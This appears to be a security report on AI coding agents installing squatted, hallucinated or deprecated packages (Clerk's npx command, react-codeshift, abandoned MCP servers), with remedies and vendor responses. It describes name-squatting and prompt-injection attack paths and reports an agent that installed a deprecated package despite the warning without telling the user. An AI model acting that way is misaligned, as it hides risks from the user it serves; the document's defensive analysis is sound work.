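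`npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`

The npx program comes with npm and runs commands stored in packages. If the project already has a package containing the command, npx uses that copy. Otherwise, it treats the command as a package name, downloads the package with that name from npm and runs it.

Clerk's command is part of a package called @clerk/eslint-plugin, which the same page tells readers to install first. A developer who followed the page in order got Clerk's tool. But when an agent ran the command without installing the package, npx looked for one called clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, which Clerk hadn't published.

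Someone else had. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), a 24 July entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, reports that the stranger's package had no working features. During installation, it sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server.

The database describes the package as a reconnaissance probe, which is more exact than "malware", the term used in news reports. The package sent its publisher information about who was installing it, and the publisher could have followed it with a more harmful version. The Pandex packages also reported back to a server, so this publisher may have been another researcher. Mondo reports that nobody knows whether the package infected anyone.

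Clerk corrected the page after the researchers' warning. According to Xakep, the company said that agents were safe if they had got the command from its own plugin. The Clerk documentation now gives a longer command:

`npx --package @clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`

This version gives npx the name of the package that contains the command. Only Clerk can publish under @clerk on npm, so the new command is safe even on a machine that doesn't have the plugin.

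### Why a careful search doesn't help

An agent that followed a search-first rule would have searched for Clerk's documentation, opened the genuine site and copied the wrong command from it. If it had then searched for the package name, it would probably have found Clerk's page again, which would have seemed to confirm the name.

An address-source rule fails too, because the agent was allowed to open the page where it found the name. Even the stricter version, which ignores links inside fetched pages, wouldn't have applied to Clerk's command, because the command contains a package name and no web address.

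A filter for malicious instructions won't catch these cases either, because the company's instruction is innocent. The danger comes when someone else claims the name in it. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, contrasts this with prompt injection, in which someone plants harmful text on purpose.

An application could later have compared publishers and detected that the package was outside Clerk's namespace. Disabling install scripts would probably have stopped this package, since it had no other code. Few applications do either of these by default, so the simplest remedy is for the owner to publish the right name.

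### How one invented name reached 237 repositories

Dangling references also spread from one project to another. The best-documented example is react-codeshift, a made-up package name that Charlie Eriksen registered in January 2026 before an attacker could. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to one update to a GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. The update added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review, and at least two of them included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift through npx.

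Other people then copied the repository, and about 100 forks kept the file in the same place. One user put the file in more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone translated it into Japanese. Another person replaced npx with bunx, a similar program, but kept the made-up name. None of the 237 repositories was a major project.

Eriksen found the name react-codeshift by collecting npx commands from public files and checking whether each package existed. After he registered it, the package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because other services copy and scan it. Such downloads usually stop after that, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four a day.

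He concludes that agents were following the skills' instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who made each request, and a person copying the command would be counted the same way. Pandex's records of the programs behind each installation are better evidence that agents act on dangling references.

No existing owner could easily have prevented this, because the developers of jscodeshift and react-codemod had no reason to expect a blend of their packages' names. Whoever published the skills was best placed to catch it. Eriksen recommends reviewing skills as carefully as code, and checking that each package exists and comes from the expected publisher.

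Checking only that the package exists would no longer catch react-codeshift, because Eriksen's placeholder now has the name. An agent that runs the command gets a harmless package instead of a working tool.

### Register first, then write the instructions

Both cases suggest that an owner should publish a package or register a domain before its name appears in any document. Publishing on npm and PyPI is free. A writer who doesn't know the final name yet can use a placeholder that nobody can register, such as example.com for a website or a package name with characters the registry forbids.

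Owners who find a dangling reference should also register the missing name before they correct the text. A correction fixes one page, but the old command remains in forks, translations and models' training data. Registering the name protects anyone who follows those copies. The owner still has to correct the text, because users who get a placeholder don't have the program they need. If a stranger already has the name, as in Clerk's case, the owner has to correct the text quickly and ask the registry to remove the package.

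Owners should put the full identifier in install commands. For a GitHub project, that includes the account name, as in kavishdevar/librepods rather than just librepods. For a skill, it includes the publisher's name. Announcements and social media posts should also give the full identifier, because users may copy it from there into a request to an agent.

PyPI package names don't include an owner, but maintainers can put the install name next to the import name in their documentation wherever the two differ. For example, users install tabula-py but import tabula.

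An owner also has to correct every version of a command. Eriksen notes that bunx and the equivalent commands in pnpm and yarn all download from npm, so a missing name is equally dangerous in each. Clerk's page now names the package in the commands for all four programs.

### Choose names that agents get right

Publishers can prevent some of the mistakes that OpenClaw made with mismatched names. The publisher of ddg-web-search, for example, could change the skill's title from "DuckDuckGo Web Search" to "DDG Web Search". This is safer than changing the identifier because existing install commands keep working. People who search for "DuckDuckGo" may have more trouble finding the skill, so the full name should stay in the description.

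The publisher of a new skill can choose a title and identifier that match, and leave out words that agents tend to drop, such as "skill" and "setup". A publisher who writes in Chinese could add an English description, which might help the skill appear in English searches.

When models get a repository's owner wrong, they usually repeat the project's name. A developer starting a project called atlas-notes could make that guess correct by creating a free GitHub organisation called atlas-notes and putting the repository there. This works only if the name is available, and it doesn't help when a model invents a different owner.

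### Keep control of old names

Owners shouldn't give up a name just because they have stopped using it. When the programmer Simon Willison renamed his package llm-claude-3 to llm-anthropic, he left a package under the old name that only installs the new one. Willison (2025) built it from a template he had made for renaming packages on PyPI. Anyone who follows an old tutorial gets the current software, and no stranger can take the old name while he keeps it.

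A forwarding package works better than a warning, because agents don't always act on warnings. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a session in which an agent looked up a tool server, learned that its owner had deprecated the package, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

Domains are harder to keep because the owner has to pay for them every year. Before letting one lapse, the owner should remove it from the documentation and from any package or script that contacts it. The owner can't edit other people's copies, so a domain that once appeared in a widely used install command may be worth renewing for years. Free subdomains at hosting services need the same care, because deleting a demonstration site can release its address to the next customer who asks for it.

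### Test every command and address

A large documentation site contains too many references for anyone to check by eye. *Clerk — Agent Score* (2026), a report from the documentation company Fern's automatic checker, found that Clerk's llms.txt had 297,392 characters and 2,459 links in April. The checker tested a sample of ten links to Clerk's own site, and all worked. This kind of check wouldn't find a missing npm package, because the package name isn't a link.

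A better test would follow Eriksen's approach and collect all the package names and domains that the documentation tells people to use. A script can then check the registry to see whether each name exists and whether the expected publisher controls it. The script should also read llms.txt, llms-full.txt and any skills the owner distributes. If a plugin generates those files, the owner has to correct the pages they come from, or the next export will repeat the mistake.

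The test should also run the commands on a clean machine. Clerk's old command worked on any computer that already had the plugin, probably including its developers' own. On a machine without the plugin, npx would have returned a missing-package error until the stranger published the package. After that, the test would have installed the stranger's code, so it should check the publisher first and run in a container without passwords or access keys.

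Owners should repeat the test every week or so, even if nobody has edited the documentation. A correct reference can become dangerous when another company abandons a domain or deletes a package. The weekly run can also compare llms.txt with the last approved version to detect unauthorised changes.

### Claim a few obvious variants

The most obvious variant to claim is a command that appears after npx in the documentation. Clerk could have published its own small package called clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, which would have protected users even if they followed the old instructions. An owner who publishes under an npm scope might also claim the main package's name without the scope, because people and models may leave the scope out.

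Strangers have also published packages under other names resembling Clerk's. Strobes' *MAL-2026-410* (2026) records a malicious npm package called clerk-js from January. OSV's *MAL-2026-5385* describes one called @0xlr/clerk-auth, whose publisher wrote that the company should register clerk-auth. The package sent information from the installer's computer, including any access keys stored in its environment settings, to an outside server. "Clerk" is an ordinary word, so the target may have been another company that uses the name clerk-auth internally.

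Claiming more names becomes less worthwhile after the first few, and nobody would have thought to claim react-codeshift in advance. Bulk registration also takes names that other developers might want. Owners can reasonably claim only the names in their own commands and one or two common mistakes, since registries are better placed to reserve the rest.

### What small projects can afford

Volunteers maintain much of the software that agents install, and they can't be expected to run a security department. Most of these duties take little effort, though, especially at the start of a project.

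| Duty | Work involved | Can a volunteer project do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Register a name before documenting it | A few minutes per package; a yearly fee for a domain | Yes for packages; better to avoid a separate domain |
| Write full identifiers in install commands | One edit, then a habit | Yes |
| Match display names to identifiers | Almost none for a new project | Yes |
| Keep old names after a rename | One small forwarding package; yearly fees for old domains | Yes for packages; domains may cost too much |
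| Test the documentation automatically | A few hours to set up, then occasional repairs | A simple version, or a manual check before each release |
| Claim obvious variants | A few minutes per name, plus keeping the account secure | One or two names |

A volunteer with only an hour to spare should start by correcting the install commands, which is free, helps human users as well as agents, and doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. The next step is to check that every package in the documentation exists and belongs to the right publisher, which for a small project may mean looking up five or ten names.

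Continuing duties are less realistic because many volunteers eventually stop maintaining their software. Tom's Hardware cites an analysis of 13 million packages in which about 30 to nearly 60 per cent of Node.js, Go and .NET packages became inactive within two years of release. Some of these were finished, but others have no one left to renew a domain or repair a failed test.

Volunteers can rely on names that don't expire. A package name on npm or PyPI normally stays with its owner without a yearly fee, but strangers can register a custom domain soon after its owner stops paying for it. A small project is therefore safer if its install command uses the package registry instead of downloading a script from the project's own website.

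## Why can no single party fix this?

A project's owner can publish the right address but can't make an agent use it. An agent's maker can require it to search first, but has no control over who registers a name on GitHub. TechRadar's *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (2026) concludes that the remedies will need different parties to work together and may take a while. Spira and colleagues sent the findings on LibrePods and ClawHub to many of those parties, who have said in response which part they consider their responsibility.

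### Ten replies

| Who replied | Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour; the risk comes from models and agents |
| Cline | 4 March | Any use of a language model carries these risks; it will consider warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | 23 March | Its bug bounty excludes prompt injection, including requests to clone an untrusted repository |
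| Google | 22 April | It has filed a bug with the product team, which will decide whether a fix is needed |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Its bounties exclude the content of prompts and answers, unless a covered service suffers a further security effect that others can verify |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | A trusted user installed the skill, and the attack crossed no security boundary |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Its bounty excludes invented identifiers, other companies' applications and dependency hijacking |
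| xAI | 7 May | Its bounty excludes model behaviour; reports should go to its safety team |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Invented identifiers are a real supply-chain risk, but registering one doesn't get malicious code past its checks |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Its design assumes that an attacker may control the agent, and the attack stayed inside the container |

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to ZeroClaw on 15 May and had not received an answer when they wrote their paper. They had not yet informed the makers of Windsurf and Copilot.

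GitHub has a good argument. The attacker doesn't bypass any of the site's controls or touch the real project. Someone who opens an account called librepods may have an innocent reason, and GitHub can't know which unclaimed names a model will produce next month. But GitHub attributes the risk to agents, and it sells Copilot, an agent that also fetched the researchers' copy and ran the planted script.

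OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can argue that a bounty should pay for flaws that an engineer can reproduce and fix. Models keep inventing names, and this study alone collected 1,616 different addresses. A company that paid for each one would soon have thousands of reports and no single fix for them. Anthropic can also fairly say that it can't add a search step to another company's application.

Cursor's exclusion makes sense for a coding tool, since programmers routinely clone strangers' repositories. OpenClaw's position is similar. Skills can run code by design, so once a user has chosen to trust one, it has no security barrier left to bypass. Both replies are weak because the user didn't choose the resource. The user asked for LibrePods or skill-vetter, and the agent picked someone else's resource instead.

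ClawHub holds the application responsible for converting a request into a wrong identifier, and the registry responsible for malware that gets past its scanners. That division is sensible, but ClawHub wrote the installation guide that apparently teaches agents to drop the word "skill", so the registry contributed to the conversion error too.

NanoClaw is meant only to contain an agent, and it did. Cline and Google accepted the reports but did not commit to a change. Google is in an unusually good position to make one because it supplies both Gemini CLI and the models that run in it.

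### What a refused bounty means

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but a company may still fix flaws that its bounty doesn't cover. Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rejected the reports as outside their programmes. GitHub, OpenClaw and NanoClaw went further and said their products had worked as intended.

Anthropic and xAI each also named another address for research on model behaviour. Spira and colleagues wrote to both addresses. They had received no reply from Anthropic's by the time of the paper, but xAI's safety team replied on 19 May that it was processing reports of this kind for evaluation.

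Later changes suggest that a company's refusal doesn't reliably predict what it will do next. Between January and April, Cursor's command-line tool began to search much more often when told to clone LibrePods, and its errors fell sharply. OpenClaw closed the report in May, but its August release shows users more about a skill before they install it. The report may have had nothing to do with either change. Cursor's developers could have been working on theirs before they replied.

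### Abandoned tool servers

Agents can also install the wrong software when nobody has squatted on a name. Glow Labs, the research team of the security company Glow, read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing tool servers abandoned by their developers. Glow calls the pattern MCPhantom, after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard these servers follow.

Help Net Security gives the example of a developer who asks an agent for a tool server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent installs an older server that Anthropic published as a reference for developers. The older server's repository is archived, with a notice that it will get no security updates.

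Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one that its developers no longer recommend. In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the name from its training data, and in the other 2 per cent, the user asked for the old package by name. The figures therefore can't show how often agents choose a deprecated server over the current one. The pattern appeared in several applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

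The danger in these cases is that known flaws remain unfixed, even though the identifier is real and no stranger has taken it over. Glow found four serious flaws, the worst in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. A prompt injection can make the agent start another program instead of the browser and run any command the attacker chooses. The user has approved only web browsing, but the application treats that approval as covering these actions too. Glow has seen no attacks that use this flaw.

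The deprecated packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. Many of those downloads may come from existing users whose software fetches the same package repeatedly, so the total is a poor measure of new mistakes by agents.

### Four parties that could act

Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, sees four possible sources of a fix. Each has a limit.

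Application makers could refuse deprecated servers or warn the user about them, including those already on the machine. The check would have to be in ordinary program code, because a model that decides what to do with the result may ignore it. In one session, the agent read npm's deprecation notice and went ahead anyway. Cohen objects that this remedy works only if every application adopts it. Protecting everyone would require that, but even a single application that refuses deprecated servers makes its own users safer.

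Model vendors could update what their models know, but Cohen thinks this is unlikely because of the expense. Vendors do release new models often, and newer training data will contain the archive notices. But it will also contain years of tutorials with the old install command, so a later training cutoff may not change the model's answer.

The package's owners could fix the flaws, and only that would protect people who keep using the old servers. But the maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because the server has been unmaintained since May 2025. They offered to look into marking the npm package as deprecated. Deprecation produces a warning, but npx still installs the package.

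The owners can't withdraw it either. npm won't let an owner remove an established package if it had 300 or more downloads in the past week, if it has more than one owner, or if other public packages depend on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and has six owners. npm is strict because in 2016 a developer removed a tiny package called left-pad, and software all over the world stopped building. npm itself removes malware, but Cohen found no case of it removing a package for being vulnerable.

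An owner could instead publish a final version that only prints the name of the replacement. That would direct new users to the right server but break the setups of people who depend on the old one.

Finally, security companies can use hooks. Many agent applications can call an outside program before running a command and let it block the command. Cohen points out that this works today, without waiting for anyone else. Glow is a security company, so it has an interest in recommending hooks. They also protect only the organisations that install them. Hooks may still be the most practical choice for a large company, whose other defences are likely to miss these servers. A trusted process installing a public package looks routine to a monitoring program. A dependency scanner checks a list of packages, and npx runs the server without adding it to one.

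The replies to Spira and colleagues suggest that responsibility is hard to assign because the roles belong to different companies. MCPhantom complicates that explanation with a case where one company holds several roles. When Claude Code installs the old GitHub server, Anthropic makes the model and the application, and it originally published the server. This overlap makes a fix easier to arrange, but someone still has to decide to do the work.

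### A fixed version that kept changing

Protection can also fail when several parties have each taken a reasonable precaution. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation at the network-security company Corelight where the configuration named an exact release for each tool server. One server still ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages over five weeks. 23 of its 69 packages changed versions, including the one that handles encryption.

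The servers started through uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. For one community-made server, the developers had supplied a lockfile with hashes, and the administrator had pinned the server's version. But uvx ignored the lockfile and used the package's general list of dependencies, so it fetched about 60 supporting packages from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. It could have installed a malicious release of any of them, even one that was online for only a few hours.

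In this case, the user could solve the problem alone. Corelight installed five servers once from lockfiles with hashes, started them directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their packages never changed. The drawback is that packages frozen this way can be out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security, so someone has to keep reviewing and updating a frozen server.

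Corelight also reviewed 35 tool servers and found that 23 of them, when installed as recommended, could bring in new dependencies this way. James Lagermann, who found the problem, notified the maintainers or the services that distribute the servers. He reports that one exchange for agents changed its security review and that one vendor is repackaging its server. Two known changes are a modest result, but each party could act alone because the exchange controls what it accepts and the vendor controls how people install its server.

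### Who pays and who benefits

The next table sets out the main remedies in the same way. The last column assumes that everyone else carries on as before.

| Remedy | Who must act | Who bears the cost | Who benefits | What it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search before every fetch | Application maker | The maker and its users, in search fees and waiting time | Its own users | Prevents most invented repository addresses; lookalikes remain |
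| Open only addresses from approved sources | Application maker | Its users, who sometimes have to supply a link | Its own users | Blocks most invented addresses if the rule covers the terminal |
| Keep the model from writing unlisted package names | Model vendor, or a company that runs its own model | Whoever runs the model, in slightly slower answers | Everyone who uses that model | Prevents unregistered names, but not squatted ones |
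| Reserve likely wrong names | Registry | The registry, and people with good reasons to want the names | Users of every application | Protects the names on the list, on that registry only |
| Make repository names unique | Registry | Developers who lose a name or have to rename a fork | Users of every application | Stops exact copies under another owner; altered names stay free |
| Correct install commands and keep old names | Resource owner | The owner, mostly in time | Everyone who follows the documentation | Protects that one project |
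| Check installations through a hook | The user's organisation | The organisation, in fees and upkeep | The organisation | Stops whatever the check recognises |

An application maker that pays to add a search step can offer its own customers a safer product. A registry that reserves names helps the users of every application, including those whose makers did nothing, and has to handle complaints from people who want the reserved names. Registries therefore have less reason to act than their control over names would suggest, unless, like GitHub, they also sell an agent.

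Two remedies together may achieve less than you would expect from their separate results. In the Cursor experiment, searching in every run might have left about 18 per cent of the wrong addresses. On GitHub, reserving five names would have left about 44 per cent of the answers an attacker could have used. Multiplying these figures gives 8 per cent, which may understate how much of the problem would remain.

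Reserved names would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes after a search than before it, though that calculation treats the two shares as equal. In the Gemini CLI test, the few wrong addresses that followed a search all belonged to existing accounts, which a registry can't reserve. So for repositories, reserved names mainly protect people whose application doesn't search. That protection is still useful because people keep using old versions and carelessly built applications.

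### Is collaboration necessary?

A search-first rule mostly doesn't require several parties to cooperate. Four of the six models that Spira and colleagues ran in Cursor's command-line tool had error rates of 1.5 to 8 per cent on recent projects, and all four searched often. GitHub hadn't changed its naming rules, and the project owners had done nothing special. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse in the same tool because it usually didn't search. Cursor's maker could require the search, or Anthropic could train its models to search more, and neither would need the other's agreement.

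The application depends on someone else's search index, but it can buy access to one, as it does with a model, without coordinating with the company that runs it. Searching before fetching doesn't help when a registry ranks a lookalike first, because only the registry can correct the ranking.

Other remedies also work without agreement. Anthropic introduced its rule on address sources by itself, and Clerk corrected its own documentation.

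TechRadar's claim is much stronger for names. ClawHub can reserve "vetter" on its own site but not on npm. If GitHub made repository names unique, an exemption for forks would be safe only if applications read the fork label. Web domains are harder still, because many companies sell them and none can reserve every name a model might invent.

Collaboration matters most for lists of invented names because different parties hold the necessary knowledge. A model vendor can prompt its model a thousand times for a trending project's address and record the wrong answers. The registry can see which nonexistent addresses agents request, and only the registry can block them. The project's owner knows the correct address and any planned name change. A list compiled by only one of them will have gaps that another could easily fill.

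### A shared record of official names

One form of cooperation would be a record that applications can read automatically. For each resource, it could contain:

- the short name and the full identifier
- the owner's website, with a link from that site back to the resource
- any earlier names
- the status, such as current, deprecated or withdrawn
- the identifier of the replacement, if there is one

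The link back prevents a stranger from claiming a connection with someone else's project. The official MCP registry already uses this idea for packages. An npm package must contain the name of its tool server, so a publisher can't attach another developer's package to their own entry.

The last field would help with abandoned servers. npm lets an owner attach a deprecation message to a package, and an application can easily detect it. But the message is free text, so a program can't reliably extract a replacement's name from it. With a separate field for that name, the application could refuse the old GitHub server and offer the one that GitHub maintains.

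A shared record would also inherit the weaknesses of its sources. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that registries of tool servers lack vetting. One of them, mcp.so, could leak the access tokens of server owners, which would let an attacker insert malicious content into a harmless server. If many applications relied on one record, an attacker with a stolen account could mislead all of them.

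The record can't settle which project a user meant, either. A stranger could submit a valid entry for librepods/librepods, with a website that links back to it. The application would then find two projects called LibrePods. It could at least detect the ambiguity, but it would still have to compare the projects' age and popularity or ask the user.

### A channel for invented names

Researchers who find a dangerous name currently have to work out whom to tell. Spira and colleagues contacted at least 11 companies and projects. The ten dated replies in the table arrived over 108 days, although the researchers may not have written to everyone at the same time.

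Attackers can register an invented domain within weeks. Kumari's *What is AI squatting?* describes one such domain, for a postal service's marketplace, that was still free when Unit 42 recorded it. Criminals registered it 23 days later. If Unit 42 had been able to pass the name to the postal service at once, the service would have had three weeks to buy the domain at the ordinary registration price.

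That example relies on hindsight. Unit 42's models produced tens of thousands of addresses at unregistered domains, and a postal service that received them all would ignore most. Reports would need to include how often each name came up, and with which models and kinds of request. The marketplace domain would have ranked high, because both models produced it at every level of randomness.

The channel would also have to send each report to a party that can act on it. A missing package name should go to the registry, an invented domain to the company whose brand it resembles, and a dangling reference to the owner of the documentation. Application makers could receive all three kinds of report and block the names while the other parties decide what to do. The reports would have to stay private at first.

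### Common defaults

Application makers could also agree on what an agent does before an unfamiliar download. Under a common default, the agent might have to search first, show the user who owns the result, refuse deprecated packages and ask which project the user meant if two fit the request. None of this needs new technology. An agreement would help because an application that asks more questions can look less convenient than a competitor that asks none.

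Shared defaults would also weaken Cohen's objection, since a user who switched applications would keep the same protection. Applications could start with hooks. If they all described a planned installation to a hook in the same format, one free check could work in all of them, and both volunteers and large companies could use it.

The disadvantage of a common default is that every application would miss the same attacks. If they all trusted the same search index, an attacker who ranked first in that index would reach all of them. It would be safer to agree on which checks to make and leave each application free to choose its sources.

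### Standards and security bodies

Public bodies have begun to record the problem. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026), which uses Spira and colleagues' name for their attack. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD states that entries don't represent its official views. The monitor makes the attack easier to find but sets no rules.

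The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, is better placed to set such rules. But the major changes it lists for the protocol's 28 July revision govern how an application talks to a tool server it has already chosen. They include changes to how a server keeps track of a session and to the format in which tools describe their inputs, as well as stricter authorisation over the web. The official MCP registry's naming rules are more relevant to which server to choose, but the registry is still in preview.

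Existing systems for reporting software flaws fit this problem poorly. The CVE system numbers each publicly known flaw in a product, and NIST, the US standards institute, adds details in its National Vulnerability Database. An unclaimed name that models tend to invent isn't a flaw in any one product. OpenClaw gave a similar reason for closing its report, saying that prompt injection doesn't qualify unless it gets past a control such as a sandbox or an allowlist. Even the flaws that Glow found in the abandoned servers have no CVE numbers, so a scanner that relies on those numbers won't report them.

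The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a public collection of reports on malicious packages. Those reports feed the OSV database, which lists the package a stranger published under the name of Clerk's command. Registries and applications can check the collection automatically, so it already does part of what a shared channel would do. But a malicious package can be reported only after someone has published it and taken the name.
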